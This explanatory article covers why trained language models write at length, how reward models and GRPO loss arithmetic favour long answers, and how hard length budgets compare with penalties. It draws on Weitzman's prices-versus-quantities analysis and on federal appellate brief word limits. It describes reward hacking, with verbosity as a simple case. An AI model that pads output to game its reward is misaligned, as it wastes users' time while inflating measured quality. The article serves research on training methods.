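# Hard length budgets versus learned penalties for controlling verbosity in AI training

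## Why trained models write at length

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to give longer answers than their readers need. *Verbosity* means the part of an answer's length that adds nothing the reader needs. Length alone does no harm, since a proof needs more room than the name of a capital city. Models are verbose partly because developers train them by rewarding some answers over others, and the rewards often rise with length whether or not the extra text helps. One remedy is a hard budget, which sets a maximum length. Text within the limit incurs no penalty, and the training system cuts off any text beyond it or gives that text no reward. The other remedy is to change the reward, either by subtracting a penalty for extra text at a rate someone sets by hand or by estimating from data how much of the reward is due to length and removing that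 part.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. It generates one token at a time, drawing each according to the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and stops when it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The length of an answer therefore depends on how soon the end marker becomes likely, and training can make that happen earlier or later.

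A model first learns from a vast body of text and then from sample answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. After that, developers turn to preferences. People, or another model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any answer a single score. The formula that links scores to picks comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

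$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $R$ is the score. The chance that one answer is preferred over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an answer that leads by one point, and 88% for one that leads by two.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to raise its score. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A second term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point:

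$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have diverged, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar set-ups. In one, an AI judge replaces the human raters, and in the other, an automatic check replaces the reward model, for instance by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without serving the purpose behind it, and the survey lists verbosity among its simplest forms.

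Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum, over all its tokens, of the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Because the reward is a sum, that gap can grow with the number of tokens alone. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives this as its reason for dividing the sum by the answer's length.

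Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is used to train many models that reason at length, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

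### A reward that favours length

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to an answer's score for every token, regardless of content. If two answers are equally good but one has 100 needless tokens, or about 75 words, the padded answer scores one point higher. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, instead of 50%.

Optimisation then magnifies this bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a value from published experiments, one extra point of reward multiplies the relative odds of the padded answer by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. No training run gets near that solution, but the figure illustrates how small a bias can matter. The constant 0.01 is also a simplification. *Bias Fitting to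 Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) treats the relation between length and reward as a curve and criticises earlier work for assuming a straight line.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. It used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by today's standards, and three sets of preference data. The paper sorted answers from before and after RLHF into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bucket. The gain within buckets came from something other than length, and the rest came from answers moving into longer buckets.

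| Preference data | Who or what chose the better answer | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Votes on StackExchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | Automatic labels from the prompts used | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

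The 2% figure for WebGPT may not be reliable, because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped and few answers shared a bucket. When the researchers tripled the penalty for drifting from the original model, the lengths stayed closer together and the share rose to 15%. Stack's share may be inflated, since its answers were already close to the length limit before RLHF and had little room to grow.

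In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained the model without a reward model, rewarding it only for coming close to a target length. Against the model before RLHF, this length-only training won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour long answers. But that bias cannot fully explain the results, because taking the longest of eight samples from the pre-RLHF model won only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those samples were longer than the answers from length-only training. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetitive padding and led to fuller description. A target length was therefore enough to reproduce most of the measured benefit, but this does not show that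 the benefit came only from length.

The raters' preference for longer answers appears modest in the table, but the trained reward models' preference was much stronger. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues attributed the difference to how reward models learn. The models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they learned to rank confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer.

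### A loss that goes easy on long mistakes

Length can also grow when the reward takes no notice of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the reason in GRPO's arithmetic. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, the quantity GRPO maximises is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{G\, n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \rho_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $n_i$ the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $\hat{A}_i$ its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The trouble lies in the division by $n_i$. Take a wrong answer with an advantage of −1. If it has 100 tokens, each carries a push of −0.01, and if it has 1,000, each carries −0.001. The longer mistake gets a tenth of the discouragement per token. For right answers the same division works the other way and strengthens short ones.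 A model that often fails thus drifts towards long failures.

The flaw is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm GRPO builds on, and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They guess that programmers carried the division over from the first stage of training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

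Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by length or by the spread of the rewards. They compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using competition mathematics and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test sets substantially shorter while maintaining reasoning performance. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier.

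Other experiments also suggest that wrong answers drive much of the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong answers together produces longer outputs than training on right ones alone. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the discouraging updates alone reproduced the early surge in length, and the encouraging ones did not. That surge depended on dividing by the spread of the rewards, which is GRPO's other divisor, so that divisor also contributes to the growth. The effect can be small early in training. *R²PO* (2026) found that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens while right ones stayed at 212, on a sample of only 100 questions.

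Researchers disagree about how much the division by length matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and that the bias does more damage in a related method called GSPO. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's responses kept getting longer even without the division, under a loss that weights tokens rather than whole answers. When the developers doubled the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses became nearly twice as long, with only a marginal gain in reward. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory, because weighting by token lets the longer side of the group, right or wrong, dominate the update. The per-answer division appears to contribute to long outputs but not to explain them fully.

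### Whether the bias has lasted

Developers have since fixed some of this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct. Each model had to rank a correct answer above a wrong one of about 184 words. The correct answer was either about 171 words long or padded to 477. Padding changed the success rate of all five models, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but picked the padded ones at a high rate. Several newer models sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

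The correlation between reward and length also depends on how it is measured. Lamparth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.316 across five reward models when they pooled all prompts, while Fein and colleagues found only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. Presumably part of the pooled figure comes from prompts that call for long answers and get good ones. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a training dataset, also downplays the problem. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the chosen answer was on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and it was the longest of the five 30.8% of the time. Chance would give 20%, so some bias toward longer answers remains, and training applies it repeatedly.

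The models people use still write too much. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a few words or a single line of code, and counted the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added unrequested diameters and comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the tersest model, with a typical excess of 23 characters. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Few benchmarks measure verbosity itself, as this one does, but its results cannot show which part of training produced it.

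Models also seem to write more than necessary on harder questions. The expert reference answers in *Legal Research Bench* (2026) average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, and only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts. The extra words were largely headings, background law and step-by-step treatment of uncontested points. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with about 990 words, so the higher scores probably came from greater capability rather than length.

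### The answer and the reasoning before it

Many current models respond to a prompt by first working through the problem in text the user may never see, then writing an answer. Padding in the answer wastes the reader's time. The reasoning text uses computation and delays the answer, but it can also be what makes the answer right. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models.

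It is hard to tell from a token count how much of that growth is waste. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained several small models under length controls of varying strength and found that accuracy often peaked at a middle length. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of a set of competition problems at around 6,600 tokens per response, but only 19.5% without a length penalty, when it used over 12,000. Yet when the researchers sampled many responses to each problem and took the most common final answer, accuracy kept improving with length, so the longer reasoning was doing some good even where the average attempt got worse.

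Reasoning and final answers also tend to grow for different reasons. An automatic check on a mathematical result doesn't favor long prose, so when reasoning grows under such a reward, the likely causes are the loss formula and the real usefulness of thinking for longer. A reward model that reads the answer can directly make the answer longer. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed this at Tencent. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, they report that on open-ended tasks scored by a reward model, answers grew needlessly long while the reasoning before them stayed thin.

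Research on the remedies is divided in the same way. Most of the evidence on hard budgets concerns reasoning text, while most of the evidence on learned corrections concerns answers, so a success in one setting may not carry over to the other. Human writers are a further comparison, since they have worked under word and page limits for much longer. In each case, the questions are whether the rule makes the text shorter, whether the text gets better or worse, and what writers, human or machine, do to get round the rule.

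## A limit and a price on length compared

A hard budget and a length penalty both make long answers less rewarding in training. The penalty applies to every token, while the budget has no effect on answers within the limit. This difference determines how well each method works when questions vary in difficulty or when the reward mistakenly favors longer or shorter answers.

### Three definitions

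With $R$ for the reward and $\pi$ for the model in training, as before, and $n(y)$ for the length of answer $y$ in tokens, a *hard budget* of $B$ tokens means

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to } n(y) \le B \text{ for every answer.}$$

Developers can enforce the limit with truncation or a gate. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Truncation stops the answer at the limit and scores the part written so far. A gate lets the answer finish but gives it zero if it ran over the limit, even when it is correct. The gate uses more computing, but training then also covers the tokens past the limit and can discourage them.

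A *fixed penalty* charges for every token at a rate $\lambda$ that a person chooses:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y) - \lambda\, n(y)].$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the example of R-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that builds a length penalty into the RLHF objective. Large models differ in which rule they use. According to Lamb and colleagues, the penalty for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rises steadily from the first unit of length, while the penalty for Kimi K3 jumps at the limit.

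A *learned correction* aims at the error in the reward and not at length as such. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) treats a reward model's score as the sum of an unbiased score $R^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends on some feature of the answer, here its length. Training on the corrected reward means

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y) - \hat b(n(y))], \qquad \text{where } R(x,y) = R^*(x,y) + b(n(y))$$

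and $\hat b$ is an estimate of $b$ from data. If the estimate is exact, only $R^*$ remains and tokens carry no charge at all. A perfect correction therefore removes the reward for padding, but it gives the model no reason to economise on text that is slightly useful.

### Where a limit and a price agree

Suppose an answer of $n$ tokens is worth

$$V(n) = 10\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau}),$$

with $\tau = 50$ for an easy question and $\tau = 400$ for a hard one. Early tokens add the most, and the hard question needs more of them. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates the logic and is not evidence about any model.

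After $n$ tokens, the next token adds about $V'(n) = (10/\tau)\,e^{-n/\tau}$. A model penalized $\lambda$ per token keeps writing until that gain falls to $\lambda$, which happens at $n = \tau \ln(10/(\tau\lambda))$. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the easy answer stops at about 150 tokens. A cap of 150 tokens would have produced the same answer.

Suppose a single, known prompt has a concave value curve, meaning that each further token adds less than the one before. Then for every cap $B$ that binds, there is a price, $V'(B)$, that leads to the same length, so it makes no difference which rule the developer picks. In constrained optimisation, this price is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and it measures how much value one more permitted token would add.

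With two prompts, a limit and a price give different results. A price of 0.01 per token leads to about 150 tokens for the easy question and 367 for the hard one, and the answers have values of 9.5 and 6.0, or 15.5 in total. A cap of 258 tokens on each answer uses about the same total number of tokens, but the values are 9.9 and 4.8, or 14.7 in total. At 258 tokens, one more token would add 0.0011 to the value of the easy answer and 0.013 to the value of the hard one. The single cap is therefore equivalent to two very different prices, and moving tokens from the easy answer to the hard one would increase the total value.

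The cap also does not reward stopping early. The last 108 tokens of the easy answer add only 0.44 to its value, but the model writes them because they carry no penalty.

### A bias nobody noticed

If the reward model gives an unnoticed bonus of 0.009 per token, the model trained with a length penalty behaves as if the penalty were only 0.001 per token. It writes about 265 tokens on the easy question and 1,288 on the hard one. The capped model still writes 258 tokens on each.

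Suppose each token uses computing and reader's time worth 0.01, and call an answer's value minus that amount its net value. Under the price, the two answers have a net value of 10.3 without the bonus and 4.0 with it. Under the cap, they have a net value of 9.5 in both cases. A bonus of 0.009 is large relative to a price of 0.01, but the cap gives the higher net value once the bonus exceeds about 0.0048. A bonus of 0.01 cancels the price, so nothing limits length.

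Someone who knew about the bonus would have set the penalty at 0.019. A learned correction estimates the bonus instead, and errors in the estimate change the length of the answers. If it removed only 0.006 per token, the model trained with the penalty would write 168 and 509 tokens. If it removed too much, 0.012 per token, the answers would shrink to 137 and 262 tokens, with most of the loss on the hard question, where the text was still useful.

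### Weitzman's argument

Economists have studied the same choice in pollution control, where a government can limit emissions or tax them. In the standard treatment, Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a planner wants a producer to supply some good, such as clean air, and can either order a quantity or announce a price. The two methods give the same result if the planner knows all costs and benefits, but not if the producer's costs are uncertain when the planner sets the rule. An ordered quantity stays the same whatever the costs turn out to be, while a price lets the producer adjust the quantity to the costs, and the producer may adjust it too far.

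Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), $k$ the steepness with which marginal cost rises, and $m$ the steepness with which marginal benefit falls. The expected advantage of the price over the quantity is then approximately

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(k - m)}{2k^2}.$$

The price is better when marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost, and the quantity is better when it is steeper.

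For text, the good is brevity. Its cost is the value an answer loses when the model leaves tokens out, and its benefit is the time and computing saved. If every saved token is worth the same, $m$ is zero and a price does better than a limit by $\sigma^2/2k$. In the worked example, the best single limit is about 190 tokens, and it yields a net value 0.58 lower than the price does. The formula gives a difference of 0.57, using each question's own steepness for $k$.

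Sometimes the benefit of brevity changes abruptly at a certain length. A text may have to fit a form or the space left in a model's context window, and then the first token over the limit does far more harm than the one before it. In that case $m$ is large and a limit is safer than a penalty. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Paying a set rate per flight would be efficient, but the number of planes would be uncertain, and too few would be disastrous.

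So far the theory favours a price for ordinary answers. But it assumes that the producer's costs are real, so that when a producer responds to them, society gains. A model in training responds to the reward, which may be wrong. The same algebra extends to this case. If the reward overstates the worth of each token by $\varepsilon$, and $m$ is zero, the advantage of the price over a cap that binds on every prompt becomes

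$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 - \varepsilon^2}{2k}.$$

A price is better than a limit only if the value of an extra token varies more from prompt to prompt than the reward misstates it. A small $k$ widens the gap between the two, whichever is better. Weitzman warns that when marginal costs are nearly flat, a slight error in the price leads to far too much or far too little output. This is why the bonus more than tripled the length of the hard answer but less than doubled that of the easy one.

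The error also does not average out over many prompts. In Weitzman's model, prices perform better relative to quantity limits as the number of producers grows, provided the producers' costs vary independently. The needs of different prompts may be fairly independent, but a bias in one reward model can push all their answers in the same direction.

Two other conditions hold only in part. The first is that the value of an answer is concave in its length. A proof that needs 300 tokens may be worth 10 when complete and nothing before that. Any price below about 0.033 per token then yields the whole proof, and any higher price yields no answer. A cap of 258 tokens yields a worthless, unfinished proof. The second condition is that the rule stays fixed for a while. Weitzman notes that if planners could adjust their instrument continually and producers responded at once, the choice between price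 and quantity would have to rest on other grounds. Training is closer to that case than most regulation is, because a developer can change the price at every step.

### A price that adjusts itself

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use this freedom. They maximise reward subject to a limit on the *average* length of answers, because a limit on each answer would ignore that an olympiad problem needs more room than simple arithmetic. After each batch, with average length $\bar n$, they update the price:

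$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar n}{B} - 1\right).$$

The weight of the length penalty rises when answers exceed the budget on average and falls when they are under it. The weight can't go below zero, and a ceiling prevents it from getting so high that a short wrong answer outscores a long correct one. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached almost the same method by starting with a limit on every answer, then relaxing it to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the length of every possible response.

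In the worked example, an average budget of 258 tokens produces a penalty of 0.01 and answers of 150 tokens for the easy question and 367 for the hard one. When the bonus of 0.009 is added, answers lengthen at first, then the penalty rises to 0.019 and the lengths return to 150 and 367. A self-adjusting penalty combines the flexibility of a fixed penalty with a cap's resistance to bias, as long as the bias is the same for every question. If the bonus applied only to easy questions, the total would stay the same, but the easy answer would grow to about 214 tokens and the hard one would shrink to about 302.

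A penalty of this kind settles at whatever value makes the model meet its length target, and it contains no estimate of how much of the reward is bias. It is therefore not a learned correction in the sense defined above, although Lamb and colleagues call such penalties learned.

A model can also meet a budget on average while exceeding it in individual cases. Lamb and colleagues set a separate constraint for each budget because a model trained on several at once can break the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to quotas that firms can trade, such as pollution permits, which resemble a pooled token budget. It finds that tradable quotas are never the most efficient of the three instruments when the benefits are independent across goods. For example, if a batch contains two hard questions, a pooled budget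 of 516 tokens leaves 258 for each, although 367 would be useful on each.

Both methods also depart from a pure price by penalizing only the tokens above the target, $\max(0,\, n/B - 1)$. Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose this after finding that a penalty on every token made answers extremely short, and Li and colleagues chose it because they feared the same result. The worked example suggests how this can happen. On a question with $\tau$ above 1,000, even the first token adds less than 0.01, so a model penalized for every token writes nothing. That is the best choice by the example's measure, but few users would accept an empty answer.

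### Rules between a limit and a price

That one-sided charge belongs to a large family of mixed rules. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, put many of them into one formula:

$$\hat R(x,y) = C(y) + \lambda(y)\, S(y).$$

Here $C$ rewards correctness, $S$ rewards or penalises length, and $\lambda(y)$, which is different from the $\lambda$ used so far, controls when the length term counts. For truncation, $C$ is zero, $\lambda(y)$ is one, and $S$ is the ordinary reward up to the limit and the score of a failure beyond it, so a correct answer over the limit scores no better than a wrong one. Laser, the paper's own method, keeps the ordinary reward as $C$ and adds a bonus of 0.5 to correct answers that stay within a target length. A correct answer earns 1.5 if it is short enough and 1 if it isn't, while a wrong one gets −0.5.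 As under a hard budget, length doesn't affect the reward within the target, but exceeding the target reduces a correct answer's reward by only a third.

The length term of Kimi k1.5 compares each correct answer with the others in its group and gives the longest one point less than the shortest. Because that gap is fixed, the penalty per extra token depends on the range of lengths. It is 0.01 points if the shortest and longest answers differ by 100 tokens and 0.001 if they differ by 1,000.

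A penalty that starts only near the maximum is a hard budget with a softer edge. The best-known version comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - n}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < n \le L_{\max} \\[2pt] -1 & n > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

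In its experiments, the penalty began at 16,384 tokens and reached its full size at 20,480, where generation stopped. The penalty was meant to make training more stable, since a sudden one can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. *FLOORA* (2026), which applies the same formula to a model that designs floor plans, states that it does not reward shorter answers. The kind of rule depends on the width of the ramp, $L_{\text{cache}}$. Lamb and colleagues stretch the ramp from the budget to twice the budget, so it acts as a penalty on the excess length. A ramp that began at the first token would be a fixed penalty.

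The table shows several rules applied to the worked example. Each pair of lengths is for the easy and the hard question, and the net value covers both.

| Rule | Tokens | Net value | Tokens with the bonus | Net value with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.01 on every token | 150 and 367 | 10.3 | 265 and 1,288 | 4.0 |
| Cap of 258 on each answer | 258 and 258 | 9.5 | 258 and 258 | 9.5 |
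| Price of 0.01 only above 258 | 258 and 367 | 9.7 | 265 and 1,288 | 4.0 |
| Price of 0.01 with a cap of 400 | 150 and 367 | 10.3 | 265 and 400 | 9.6 |
| Self-adjusting price, average of 258 | 150 and 367 | 10.3 | 150 and 367 | 10.3 |

A fixed penalty that starts at a threshold has the weaknesses of both a pure limit and a pure penalty. Answers to easy questions expand to the threshold, and the bonus still makes answers to hard questions grow far too long. A penalty with a cap set well above normal lengths does better, because the cap has no effect until something goes wrong. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, gives the general reason. Each pure rule is a special case of the combination, so a well-chosen combination can't do worse than either.

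A target length with penalties on both sides differs from both a cap and a price. L1-Exact, one of the methods in the unified formula, subtracts $\alpha\,|n - L_T|$, where $L_T$ is the target length, so adding tokens to an answer below the target raises its reward, even if they are useless. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts shoppers' searches, rejects exact targets because a model can meet them with repetition. Targets make sense when length is part of what the model should imitate. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to write like real users, and penalises replies that are much shorter or longer than the real one. A two-sided target is closer than a cap to Weitzman's quantity, because his planner orders a specific output rather than a maximum.

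A budget that varies with difficulty is still a budget, even when it is set from data. In the worked example, caps of 150 and 367 would produce the same lengths as the price does without the bonus, and adding the bonus would not change them. But the developer must then know which question is hard, whereas under a price the model's own trade-off separates the hard question from the easy one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues judge difficulty by how many of the model's attempts at a question succeed, and give easy, medium and hard questions separate targets that they update during training. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* bases each prompt's budget on the shorter of its acceptable answers. If a bias lengthened all of those answers, the budget would grow with them, up to a fixed ceiling.

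*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) varies the penalty and keeps the limit fixed. The penalty applies only near the maximum length, and for a correct answer it is multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, its one long correct answer gets an eighth of the usual penalty. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem and looks for the smallest budget per question that keeps performance above a threshold. If both answers in the worked example had to be worth at least 6, the hard question would get 367 tokens, the same as under the price, but the easy one would get only 46.

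## Word limits on court briefs

Lawyers in the United States federal courts of appeals argue mainly in writing. The appellant, who lost in the trial court, files an opening brief. The appellee, who won, answers it, and the appellant may then file a shorter reply. A federal rule sets a hard length budget for each brief. The committee that drafts the rule publishes its debates, and researchers can compare most briefs with case outcomes.

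### From pages to words

The first federal appellate rules, from 1967, limited a principal brief (the opening brief or the answer to it) to 50 printed or 70 typewritten pages. A 1979 revision set the limit at 50 pages for both formats, as Sisk and Heise recount in *Too Many Notes* (2015).

Personal computers undermined the page limit by letting lawyers choose a compact typeface, tighten the spacing between letters and lines, or move text into single-spaced footnotes. Economists facing page limits have reformatted their work in similar ways. According to Colloton's *Report of Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (2015), the officials who oversee the rules had concluded by 1997 that software could fit up to 40% more material into the same number of pages. Courts could hardly punish this, because the briefs complied with the letter of the rule. The committee responded by limiting words instead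 of pages.

That took most of the 1990s. *A short history of the 1998 amendment to Rule 32* (Struve, 2014) traces the attempts through the committee's records. Members considered limits on characters per inch and on words per page, and they dropped a limit on total characters because some word processors counted spaces and others did not. To set a limit in words, they had to decide how many words 50 pages used to hold. Printing experts told them in 1994 that a 50-page brief typed on a 1970 office typewriter would have contained about 12,500 words, while one in a modern typeface could go far beyond 14,000 without any abuse.

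The committee proposed a limit of 12,500 words. Seven commenters objected that this would shorten briefs, and the members then voted 7 to 1 for 14,000. Some members argued that cutting off a helpful discussion does more harm than letting some briefs run long. In 1997 a few members suggested 13,000 as a better match for the old limit, but the majority did not want to reopen the controversy, and 14,000 became the rule in 1998.

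Frank Easterbrook, the judge who drafted the 1998 rule, later gave another account of the number, which Colloton reports. He said the limit came from a rule of the Seventh Circuit, a regional appeals court that had counted the words in professionally printed Supreme Court briefs. A similar count of law firms' briefs gave about 13,000 words for 50 pages. The drafters chose the larger figure partly to reduce requests for extra space, and they cared more about having a simple rule that would prevent cheating than about making briefs shorter. On either account, the limit was based on how many words fit on 50 pages, and nobody had studied how many an appeal needs.

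In 2014 the committee proposed cutting the limit to 12,500 words because it believed the 1998 conversion had lengthened briefs by mistake. The conversion assumed 280 words per page, but 210 briefs filed in the Eighth Circuit between 1995 and 1998 averaged 259. After a heated public consultation, the committee settled on 260 words per page, which gives 13,000 words for a principal brief and 6,500 for a reply. The change took effect in December 2016, according to a notice from the First Circuit.

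The law firm Duane Morris notes in *A Few Words About Word Limits* that those limits still apply. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) lists pending changes, none of which would alter the limit for principal briefs. But the national rule lets each court allow more words, and several do. The Ninth Circuit's *Circuit Rule 32-1. Length and Form of Briefs, Certificate of Compliance* (2022) keeps the old limit of 14,000 words, as does the Second Circuit. When the amendment took effect, the law firm Robins Kaplan reported that the Seventh and Federal Circuits had also kept the old limit, while the Sixth and Eighth had accepted the new one.

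### What judges and lawyers expected from a lower limit

ABA Journal's *Are longer appeals briefs better* reported at the time that most public comments opposed the cut to 12,500 words, and that judges and lawyers largely took opposite sides. All the judges of the D.C. Circuit supported the cut. The opponents included 22 law firms and public interest groups and 10 professional associations. Judge Easterbrook and the Ninth Circuit also opposed it, according to the National Law Review.

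The judges argued that lawyers fill the space they have. In the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2015), one judge describes briefs that repeat the same theme in the introduction, the facts, the summary and the argument, and expects a tighter limit to encourage lawyers to make each point crisply and once. A lawyer on the committee gave some support to this view, saying that when a trial court sets a limit of 25 pages, he files the best 25-page brief he can. He treats the limit as a target, as one would expect when there is no reward for writing less.

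The lawyers replied that the cut would affect the wrong briefs. In a simple appeal, which needs fewer than even 12,500 words, a padded brief could stay as it was, so the loss would fall on complex appeals. The worked example in the previous section showed the same weakness, since a single cap squeezed the hard question and left the easy one padded. One judge's illustration also supports their argument. He asked the committee to suppose that his court decides about 6,200 cases a year and that only 200 of them are complex. If the other 6,000 need far fewer than 14,000 words, lowering the limit by a thousand or so does little to shorten their briefs.

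A second objection was that lawyers do not know in advance which argument will win. One member had worked on *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the 2006 Supreme Court case about military trials of detainees. He and his colleagues had not expected the argument about Hamdan's exclusion from the courtroom to be decisive, and would have cut it under a shorter limit. An appellant who omits an issue, or covers it too thinly, also usually loses the right to raise it. Judges who complain about length see only the finished brief, so they can notice wasted words but not the useful arguments that a limit would remove.

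A court can let a party exceed the limit, so in principle the budget can vary with the difficulty of the case, but some courts make permission hard to get. The Third Circuit discourages such requests, and when the committee met, the Fifth Circuit required them at least 10 days before the brief was due, with a draft attached. One lawyer could not imagine a client agreeing to show the other side a draft.

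The National Immigration Justice Center suggested a softer rule that would let a lawyer exceed 12,500 words, up to 14,000, by attesting that the case was complex enough to need the space. This would mildly discourage lawyers from using the last 1,500 words, rather like the penalties in model training that begin just below the maximum length. The National Law Review thought the attestation might make lawyers hesitate, but could also become boilerplate and no longer discourage them.

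Others saw no need for new restraints. The ABA Council of Appellate Lawyers objected that the committee had identified no problem with the length of briefs. WLF's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015) agreed that many briefs are much too long but argued that lawyers who file them harm only themselves. On this view, lawyers already have a reason to be brief, because padding makes a judge less receptive. Judges have encouraged this belief. Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, wrote that judges who see a lot of words think "LOSER, LOSER". Even if he was right, long briefs don't harm only the lawyers who file them, because they also take up the court's time.

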